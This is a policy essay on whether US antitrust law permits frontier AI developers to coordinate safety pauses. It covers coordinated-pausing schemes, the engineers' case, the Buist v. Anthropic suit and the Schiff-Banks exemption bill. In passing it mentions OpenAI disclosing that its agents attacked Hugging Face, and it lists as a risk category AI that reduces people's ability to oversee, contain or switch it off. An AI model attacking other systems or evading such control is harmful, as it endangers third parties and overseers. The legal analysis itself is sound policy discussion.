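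Release delays are harder to classify because they can have a good security purpose. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a case in which several American developers have models with similar hacking abilities. If one developer limits its model to trusted partners, a Chinese laboratory can still distil another developer's model. The restriction works only if the developers coordinate it, but that coordination may be an unlawful limit on output. Developers that wanted to give the government 90 days instead of 30 to test a model before release would have the same problem.

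### Why a credible pause is easier to condemn

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out the most developed scheme for a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and would not release similar models or publish related research. Other developers would learn of the result and stop comparable work. None would resume until the danger had been investigated and the necessary safeguards were in place.

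Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of the scheme's four versions. The judgements about whether each would hold are rougher.

| Version | What a developer commits to | Would it hold? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press it to stop | Only while each developer wants to stop | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | Probably, if penalties are high enough | High |
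| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that can tell it to stop | Probably, if the auditor has good access | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a statute or regulation | Yes, if the government enforces it | Very low |

Developers have strong reasons to break a pause. If a developer could gain $2 billion by secretly continuing to train its model, and inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable. No company would accept a penalty that large without a detailed contract defining which models are covered, how inspectors check for cheating and when work can resume. A plaintiff could use that contract to prove both an agreement and its terms.

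Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each of Anthropic's own requirements for a credible pause would help a plaintiff prove an agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic described several well-resourced laboratories in different countries agreeing to stop under the same conditions and checking that the others had done so. It also wanted rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. These are sensible requirements for making a pause work.

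Using an auditor reduces the problem but does not remove it. The developers would have no contract with each other, but each would agree to stop when the auditor reported that a competitor's model had failed. In a similar case in 2015, an appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, even though each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. A developer could safely agree to stop when its own model failed, but it would have much less reason to sign if its rivals could carry on.

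A legal requirement largely avoids the competition-law problem, because a company that obeys an order isn't conspiring with anyone. An independent agency that could issue such orders would therefore be more useful in arranging a pause than one that could only bring the companies together. Informal approval from officials would not be enough. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their programme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme.

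### The engineers' safety defence

Developers who had to defend a pause in court would say that it made the public safer. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from giving clients prices to compare before the client had chosen an engineer. The society defended the ban with an argument in four steps:

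1. If engineers compete on price, clients will tend to choose the cheapest.
2. To offer a low price, engineers will spend less time and care on their designs.
3. Careless designs endanger the public.
4. The ban on competitive bidding is therefore a reasonable restraint.

The trial court made no findings on whether competition really produced dangerous buildings, because it thought the ban was unlawful on its face. The Supreme Court agreed. It reasoned that even if competition sometimes led to bad engineering, competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". None of the eight justices who took part thought the ban lawful, although two were reluctant to condemn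 every professional rule that reduced competition.

The argument for pausing AI development has much the same form. Customers and investors reward the first company to release a better model, companies cut testing to be first, and poorly tested models endanger the public, so the companies should agree to slow down.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI differently because its risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and borne mostly by people outside the transaction. Such risks are a good reason to doubt that competition will produce enough safety.

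It is a weaker legal argument, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The society had already relied on danger to the public, and the Court rejected its defence. The Court reasoned that it is for Congress to decide whether a market needs less competition. A larger danger makes it more urgent for Congress to act, but it doesn't obviously give companies the right to act instead. In 2021, in a case about payments to college athletes, the Court relied on the engineers' case when it refused to excuse restraints on the ground that they served important social goals.

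Developers could limit a pause to models that failed a particular test and end it once they had fixed the fault, whereas the engineers' ban covered ordinary projects as well as dangerous ones and had no end date. Those limits might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the companies would still need a benefit that the court was willing to count.

Their best chance is probably to argue that the pause improves the product. A company that buys an AI agent doesn't want it to break into other companies' computers, so a short delay to fix that fault might make the agent better for customers. This argument would be much less convincing for a model that is useful to every customer but could help a terrorist make a weapon.

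A judge might also hesitate to order companies to resume dangerous training, because courts consider the public interest before granting an injunction, but subscribers could still sue for damages.

### How much room existing law leaves

None of this makes ordinary safety work illegal. Felstead, who favours new legal protection, accepts that joint testing, incident reports and jointly developed safety models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most of them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, but it generally doesn't cover agreements to restrict the sale or supply of a product.

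In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that the companies could hold properly structured safety talks in the meantime.

A developer that finds a way around its model's safeguards could send a technical description to a neutral body, which would remove customer details and pass it on to other developers. Each developer could then test its own models and decide alone whether to delay them. If the companies kept launch dates and prices out of the discussion and made no promises to each other, an antitrust case against them would be hard to win.

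Hanley and Rao seem right about most information sharing and testing. Their argument is weaker if the aim is to make several companies slow down, because separate decisions leave each company free to resume whenever it suspects that a rival has done so. Companies also have to consider that a case they win after four years may still have cost them tens of millions of dollars and exposed their internal messages.

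### Evidence that legal fear deters cooperation

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, he testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He also said that America's lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation.

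This testimony is fairly persuasive. The companies have a strong commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, so if they weren't discussing how to prevent it, lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason. However, the Forum has a reason to emphasise the obstacle, because it represents companies that want more legal protection.

The other evidence is weaker. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame cautious company lawyers, but they do so in off-the-record discussions that outsiders cannot check. Several developers have asked the government for clarity, but any company would like less legal risk. The article comes from people who helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, so they have an interest too, though they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

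In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about hacking because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded that the law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. Similar caution is likely to deter some lawful safety coordination in AI at some point, since there are fewer leading developers and more money is at stake.

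Developers have cooperated despite fear of antitrust law, through the Frontier Model Forum and the 2025 joint tests. The evidence suggests that this fear delays or narrows some cooperation, particularly on how to respond to a shared threat, but nobody has measured how much. There is little sign that antitrust law has ever been the main obstacle to a pause. When the Future of Life Institute asked every developer in 2023 to pause for six months, none did, and few wanted to at the time.

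The government added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They argued that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who later became the FTC's chair, dissented.

The withdrawal probably changed less for frontier AI than some of its critics imply. The guidelines offered "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to reduce competition. One zone covered research ventures that left at least three independent rivals doing comparable work. If there are six leading developers, up to three could have collaborated within that zone. A pause joined by all six would have fallen outside it because no rivals would have remained, and the zones also excluded agreements that were illegal per se.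 However, company lawyers did lose the guidelines' explanation of how officials would analyse collaborations outside the zones.

In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Mercatus Center, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked them to address AI security. By late July the agencies had issued no guidance on it. Even if they did, private plaintiffs could still sue.

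### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The employees' appeal to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

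The statement itself carries little antitrust risk, because American law protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act, even if the action would reduce competition. It could still be awkward evidence in a later case. The text, as thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, acknowledged that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If all the companies then slowed down at the same time, a plaintiff could argue that they must have agreed to, since none would have done it otherwise. Courts see it as one sign of a conspiracy when companies act in ways that make sense only if their rivals do the same.

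Some later appeals went to the companies themselves. A letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged all frontier laboratories to establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Such a letter gives the companies no legal protection, because a state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises the conduct.

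On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would later seek a global arrangement. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

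Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection matters even if Amodei's concern is sincere, because a slowdown could preserve the leader's position.

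On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, so that subscribers got less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

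Stan notes that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and sincere concerns would be no defence under the per se rule. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

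The plaintiffs' weakest point is probably their claim that the developers made an agreement. Praising an essay does not commit a company to following it, and the public statements did not specify how much anyone would slow down or for how long. Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators was unilateral, and OpenAI had its own security reasons for pausing training that autumn. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which means comparing the models they received with hypothetical better ones.

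Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs than the essay, because the remark refers to private discussions. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of what the companies said to each other during those weeks. The suit was at its earliest stage in September, when it was last in the news.

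## Writing a competition-law exemption for safety coordination

Developers that want to coordinate on safety without facing a suit like *Buist v. Anthropic* need legal protection. A new exemption, meaning a statutory rule that takes defined conduct outside competition law, could protect them most. Most existing tools offer little protection against private plaintiffs, who can sue even if the government doesn't object to an agreement.

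### Tools from guidance to statute

The table runs roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Tool | Speed | Protection | Remaining exposure to private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Months to write, then immediate | Explains how officials would judge common types of conduct | Full, including triple damages |
| Review letter | Usually months | Officials state whether they intend to challenge one plan | Full |
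| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Companies file a notice within 90 days of their agreement | Rule of reason, and no triple damages | Suits for actual losses |
| 2015 cybersecurity-sharing law | Immediate while in force | Exempts exchanges of cyber threat information | Low for those exchanges, full for everything else |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Months | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Low for conduct within the agreement |
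| Rule of a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Years to set up, then months per rule | Members obey a binding rule that the government has approved | Low if the statute grants immunity, otherwise uncertain |
| New exemption | Months or years to pass | Whatever Congress chooses | Depends on the wording |

Guidance is the easiest of these to provide, and the government's recent mixed signals show why companies want it. In April 2026, as Just Security notes, the administration pledged to help companies coordinate against distillation. The same month, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who wanted to make sure that companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". A cautious company lawyer will give Assefi's remark more weight than the administration's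 pledge.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a specific plan. These often take months, according to Just Security. The delay partly reflects the agencies' priorities, since in March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of getting the information they needed. But even a fast response doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

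Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a notified research venture that broke the law would owe customers only their actual losses. The Act would suit a joint testing laboratory much better than an agreement to delay, which it generally doesn't cover. It is also written for ventures with a formal contract, which two researchers discussing a new attack are unlikely to have.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the model for most current proposals. It exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information or help each other against an attack. The exemption would cover a warning about a break-in at an AI company, but not a warning that a model can help design a pathogen. In February 2026 Congress extended the law only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so anything companies share after that date will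 be protected only if Congress renews it again. Companies are unlikely to build a permanent warning system on a law that is renewed for a few months at a time. The draft Great American AI Act would have extended it through fiscal year 2035, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the only existing tool that could protect an agreed delay. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, officials can bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that act within the agreement then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The agreement can last up to five years, and Congress exempted section 708 from the expiry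 date that applies to most of the Act.

In 2020 the government took about three months from the first public meeting to complete such an agreement on medical supplies. That would be too slow for responding to a newly discovered flaw, but fast enough for setting up a standing plan on how developers should respond to one. The main drawback is that the process can't go ahead without the president's support.

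A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could put coordination into its own rules, but its members' protection from antitrust suits would depend heavily on the government body supervising it. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Dallas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to him without giving a reason. No government body had the power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court rejected a suit over the exchange's fixed commissions because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to review them and was using it. An AI statute should grant this immunity expressly, and only for rules the supervisor has approved.

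Some lawyers think the existing tools are enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Felstead also thinks that policymakers can already reduce the fear of liability. They seem right about research, testing and warnings, but companies would need either the president's help or a new law to agree on a delay.

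### Australia, Britain and the European Union

An American law could copy Australia's system of advance approval. Australia's competition authority can authorise an agreement if the public benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and it can attach conditions and an end date. The process normally takes up to six months, but the authority can grant interim approval within days, as it did for supermarkets in March 2020. Authorisation protects companies from competition claims by private parties as well as by the authority.

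British ministers can exclude an agreement from the ban on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as they did for supermarkets in 2020. In the European Union, companies usually have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions in Article 101, and the Commission's informal guidance doesn't bind national courts. An American exemption would not protect a developer from British or EU competition law, so a worldwide delay might need clearance in several places.

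### The Schiff-Banks bill clause by clause

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, at least for a time. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action on Schiff and Banks's bill after its introduction (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

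The bill contains two exemptions. One protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk. The other protects companies that coordinate or agree to reduce such a risk by delaying or limiting the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Both extend to state antitrust law, and a company doesn't have to be a frontier developer to use them.

The bill covers AI's potential to do any of the following:

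- Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by theft or distillation, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- Substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee it, contain it or switch it off.
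- Improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- Be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of those harms, or that benefits one of the four countries.

This list leaves out fraud, discrimination and job losses, but it is still broad, because almost any model that is very good at programming could help someone make a cyber weapon. Amodei wants limits on the rate of progress partly because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that concern might fit the item on self-improvement. The companies would still have to identify a specific risk and could not rely on a general feeling that progress is too fast.

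#### Exclusive purpose

Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve any other purpose. A warning about a break-in can meet this test fairly easily, but a joint delay is harder to defend because it nearly always helps somebody commercially. A developer two months behind its rivals gains from a two-month delay even if it sincerely fears what the models can do.

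It isn't clear whether a benefit that a company merely expects would count as one of its purposes. A court would probably look at internal messages, and the company could lose its protection over a single remark about catching up with competitors.

A company that receives information must also use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. In practice, the company would probably keep the information within its security team and away from the people who plan launches.

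#### Notice before a delay

Before starting a coordinated delay, companies must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. Companies don't need to give notice to share information.

The official doesn't have to approve the notice or even reply to it, and the bill has no waiting period, so companies could stop work as soon as they send it. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay and no expiry date for the exemption.

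The notice stays secret, and officials may use it only in connection with an injunction. Secrecy protects commercial information and makes it harder for attackers to learn about an unfixed flaw. But subscribers might never find out why a product was late, and the Justice Department probably could not pass the notice to CAISI except to prepare a court case.

#### Burden of proof

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company claiming it must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. It is sensible to put this burden on the company, since it knows its own motives and the plaintiff doesn't.

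It also means the exemption would not keep companies out of court. Judges rarely decide questions of motive at the start of a case, so a developer might have to hand over its internal messages and pay for years of litigation before winning. The 2015 law gave companies more protection from litigation, because it required courts to promptly dismiss suits over qualifying exchanges of threat information.

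#### Banned conduct

The bill lists conduct that its exemption for sharing information does not permit: price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising, boycotting, and exchanging information about prices or costs. The list doesn't cover the exemption for delays, which would give companies the most opportunity to harm competition.

A plausible reason is that a plaintiff could describe almost any joint delay as a boycott or a division of the market, so applying the whole list to delays might have cancelled the exemption. An agreement on prices would fall outside the exemption anyway, because setting a price is not a way of delaying or limiting AI.

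It is less clear whether the exemption for delays would allow companies to divide up a market. Suppose two developers agree that one will hold back its biology model and the other its cybersecurity model, each citing the danger of misuse. Each would then have one market to itself. They would have to prove that their exclusive purpose was safety, but a court might infer that Congress deliberately applied the ban on market division to information sharing and not to delays. Congress could fix this by applying the list of banned conduct to both exemptions and adding that a temporary delay is not, by itself, a boycott or a division of the market.

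The list is also shorter than the one in the 2015 law, which bans exchanging customer lists and future competitive plans as well. The sponsors may have dropped customer lists because companies need to compare suspicious accounts to detect distillation. They could have kept the ban on sharing competitive plans, at least for exchanges unrelated to a delay.

#### Injunctions

The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. An administration might argue, for example, that an American delay would increase those risks by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

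However, the Attorney General could not stop a good-faith delay just because it was longer or broader than necessary. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the bill doesn't require anyone to consider whether a milder restriction would work. Six developers could hold back every model for a year when delaying one model for a month would have been enough, and still keep their protection if they acted in good faith.

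### The Latta amendment

Latta had proposed similar language in June, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The two texts share most of their structure, including the burden of proof and the gap in the list of banned conduct.

| Feature | Schiff-Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct before a delay | Coordinating and making agreements | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies |
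| Who receives notice | The Justice Department | The Justice Department and the FTC |
| Approval or waiting period | None | None |
| List of banned conduct applies to delays | No | No |
| Grounds for stopping the conduct | Failure to prove the defence, or an overall increase in risk | Bad faith, or unreasonably anticompetitive acts |
| End date | None | None |

The amendment doesn't mention agreements. Developers could discuss a delay with some confidence, but they couldn't be sure that the exemption covered a binding promise to delay, so they might still be sued over such a promise.

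The amendment would also end the exemption if either the Attorney General or the FTC determined that companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Officials could then stop an excessive delay that the Schiff-Banks bill would protect. But the amendment has no procedure for making this determination and doesn't specify whether companies would become liable for damages for what they had already done. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the officials who would make the determination, so a developer that fell out with the White House could lose its protection during a pause.

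### Three hypothetical agreements

#### A warning about stolen weights

Suppose a developer discovers that intruders used a flaw in its data-centre software to copy part of a model's weights. It sends five rivals a description of the method, the network addresses involved and a way to check for the same flaw.

The bill would protect this exchange without requiring any notice, as long as the recipients kept the information away from their commercial staff. The developer would not need to know who the intruders were if the theft created a substantial risk of, say, an attack on infrastructure. The warning is probably lawful already, so the bill would mainly let a security engineer send it without waiting for a lawyer.

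Companies could detect distillation more easily if they compared payment details and network addresses. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, reports that Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious to any one company.

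The bill would protect the comparison, but if the companies then agreed to cut off the same accounts, a plaintiff could call the agreement a boycott, which the information-sharing exemption doesn't permit. They would do better to rely on the exemption for limiting the use of AI and send a notice first. The bill oddly leaves this in doubt, even though countering distillation is one of its main purposes.

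#### A 60-day joint release delay

Three developers have each built a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. They agree not to release the models for 60 days, so that the government can test them and software makers can repair the flaws. They send the Justice Department a notice that identifies the three models and the date the delay ends.

This is the kind of delay the bill is meant to allow, and the companies could probably defend it because the danger is specific, the period is short, and the time has an obvious use. Their motive would be the hardest part to defend. If one of the three could not have released its model for 45 days anyway, it gave up very little and stopped its rivals from getting ahead.

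A delay that cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each would expose the companies to $300 million in triple damages. If the companies think they have an 80 per cent chance of proving their defence, their expected damages are $60 million (0.2 × $300 million), plus legal costs. They might accept that to avert a grave danger, but if the danger were moderate they might prefer to release the models and risk the harm.

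If the repairs took longer than expected, the companies could also extend the delay by another 60 days. They would presumably have to send a new notice, because the scope would have changed, but nobody would have to agree that the extension was necessary.

#### A pause that keeps out a new entrant

Suppose six developers agree to stop training models above a certain size until an outside auditor approves their safeguards. Two of them also sell computing power. All six promise not to supply chips, cloud services or safety tools to any company that hasn't joined, and joining requires a security programme that costs $2 billion. A start-up that was about to train a competing model can no longer rent enough computing power.

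Without an exemption, the start-up would have a strong antitrust case. But under the bill, the companies could argue that they were limiting the "training" of AI to reduce a security risk. The exemption for delays isn't confined to a company's own models, and the ban on boycotts doesn't apply to that exemption. The companies' argument would even sound reasonable if the start-up had poor security.

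The companies would still have to prove that excluding the start-up had no substantial commercial purpose. They would probably fail if the $2 billion requirement went far beyond what was needed for safety, or if they had refused to admit a well-protected competitor. But the start-up could run out of money before a court decided, and it could not learn from the secret notice what the six companies had agreed.

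Congress could prevent this fairly easily by limiting the exemption to restrictions that companies place on their own systems and requiring any joint arrangement to admit new members on equal and reasonable terms. A public authority should decide whether a start-up is too dangerous to supply.

### Opposition to an exemption

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, objected to the companies' requests on 15 September, three days after Amodei published his proposal. Ferguson noted that companies were asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought new rules would create barriers protecting the incumbents, and that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and acknowledged that the president would set the government's AI policy.

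Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar charge from the administration. In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away. According to Law360, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Schiff-Banks bill is narrower, but the example of the start-up shows that the charge partly applies to it too.

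Hanley and Rao, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, prefer properly structured safety talks under existing law. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on 17 November, quoted seven responses from a panel of antitrust experts. Only one allowed for an exemption, and it also accepted guidance as an alternative. Several of the others favored guidance or review letters.

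One panellist pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. The Chamber's panel was small and quoted anonymously, but its strong reluctance to support an exemption is notable coming from a business lobby's experts.

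Guidance, the panel's preferred solution, has a serious weakness when companies agree to delays. One member noted that the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Guidance can't change that decision or stop private suits. Opponents of an exemption who favour guidance are therefore in effect choosing to leave such agreements legally risky. This is defensible, particularly if they think that only the government should slow companies down.

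### Supporters' replies

Supporters reply that the bill is hard to abuse. Just Security points to the burden of proof, the internal controls, the notice and the possibility of an injunction, and concludes that together they make abuse "highly unlikely". This is too confident about delays, given the missing approval, time limit and ban on boycotts. (The authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.)

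A clear exemption for sharing information would probably help small developers most, contrary to the claim that it would only help large companies. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members, and a small developer can't afford weeks of legal review before it warns another company about an attack.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists supporters of the bill including Google and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Another supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument even for people who doubt that antitrust law is holding the companies back, because if companies still don't share warnings after Congress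 has protected them, they will clearly have other reasons.

The sponsors also rely on the 2015 law, which they credit with a decade of successful information sharing. That experience supports the information-sharing part of their bill, but it provides no evidence about agreements to delay products, which the 2015 law doesn't cover.

Congress could reasonably pass the exemption for sharing threat information separately from the one for agreed delays. Sharing threat information has clear benefits and limited risks, so Congress could exempt it now and restore the 2015 law's ban on exchanging competitive plans. Delays agreed between companies need review by an official with the power to reject them.

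### What an arm's-length agency would add

An independent AI agency could approve delays, attend the meetings at which companies plan them, and decide when they end.

The agency's technical knowledge would be most useful in deciding whether to approve a delay. Antitrust lawyers can judge how a delay would affect the market, but they can't easily tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether 60 days is long enough to fix the problem. The agency would already know a good deal about this from its inspections. It should approve a delay only if the danger is real, no shorter or narrower restriction would work, and other developers can join on equal terms. The Justice Department should still review the effect on competition separately, because safety officials may be too willing to accept a cartel that slows development.

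Approval is only useful if it is fast. One solution is to protect a delay provisionally for 14 days after the companies file their plan, and to let the protection lapse unless the agency approves the plan by then. Agreements between ocean shipping lines, by contrast, ordinarily take effect 45 days after filing unless the regulator intervenes. That default is convenient for companies, but it could let a cartel go ahead because an understaffed AI agency did nothing.

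In return, an approved agreement could have stronger protection than the Schiff-Banks bill offers. Courts could dismiss private suits over conduct within the approved terms, and anyone harmed by the delay could challenge the approval instead. Companies would then know their legal position before they stopped work.

US law has precedents for officials attending meetings between competitors. Under the Defense Production Act, a federal official chairs the meetings at which competitors develop a voluntary agreement. A 2006 law on pandemic preparedness let the health secretary convene competing drug companies, allowed antitrust officials to attend, and left the Attorney General to decide whether to exempt any resulting agreement from antitrust law. An observer from the AI agency could step in if companies moved from discussing a safety fault to discussing launch dates. Honest companies could also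 use the minutes to prove that they met to discuss safety.

The agency could limit each delay, perhaps to 60 days, and renew it only if new evidence showed that the danger remained. It should publish the names of the companies, the length of the delay and the general reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Customers and excluded competitors could then object before each renewal. The agency's inspectors could also check that no company was secretly continuing to train, so the companies would not need to inspect each other.

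A president who controlled the agency could misuse this power, as they could its others, for example by having the agency approve a delay that helped a favoured company.

An order would usually be better than approval if the agency could issue one, so approval would be most useful when the companies discovered a danger before the agency had enough evidence to act on its own.

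## Compelling companies to share safety information

An exemption from competition law would let a developer warn its rivals about a danger, but would not require it to. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the FBI or the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they saw no link to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. An exemption would have made no difference, because antitrust law did not stop OpenAI from telling the FBI.

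Companies have ordinary reasons not to share safety information. A report can frighten customers, give plaintiffs evidence and help competitors fix a flaw for free. A legal duty to report overrides those reasons, and because it binds every developer, an honest company isn't the only one disclosing its problems.

### Why a duty removes most of the competition problem

A developer that reports to the agency because a statute requires it isn't conspiring with anyone, just as it wouldn't be if it obeyed a compulsory pause. The same is true when the agency alone decides what to pass on to other developers.

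The antitrust risk returns if the agency passes companies' commercial plans to their competitors. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against a scheme in which 365 hardwood producers sent their trade association detailed reports on sales, prices and production, which the association circulated with advice about the market. Four years later the Court let flooring manufacturers pool figures on average costs and past sales. An AI agency should keep any commercial information it shares close to what the Court allowed in the flooring case.

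If the agency tells one developer that its closest rival has postponed a release from January to April to repair a safeguard, the developer faces less pressure to release its own model and can delay it too. Customers then lose three months of competition, and they may have no one to sue because the companies made no agreement. If companies came to rely on such messages, a plaintiff could also argue that they were using the agency to coordinate. The statute should therefore forbid the agency from passing on launch dates, prices, customer names or computing plans, even if the company that supplied them consents.

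Some safety information is commercially sensitive. A warning that models of a certain size can help design a pathogen also reveals to rivals how far another developer has progressed. Instead of passing on the warning, the agency could ask every developer to test for that ability by a set date, without saying who found it.

### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required incident reports since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model,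 so one paragraph could be enough.

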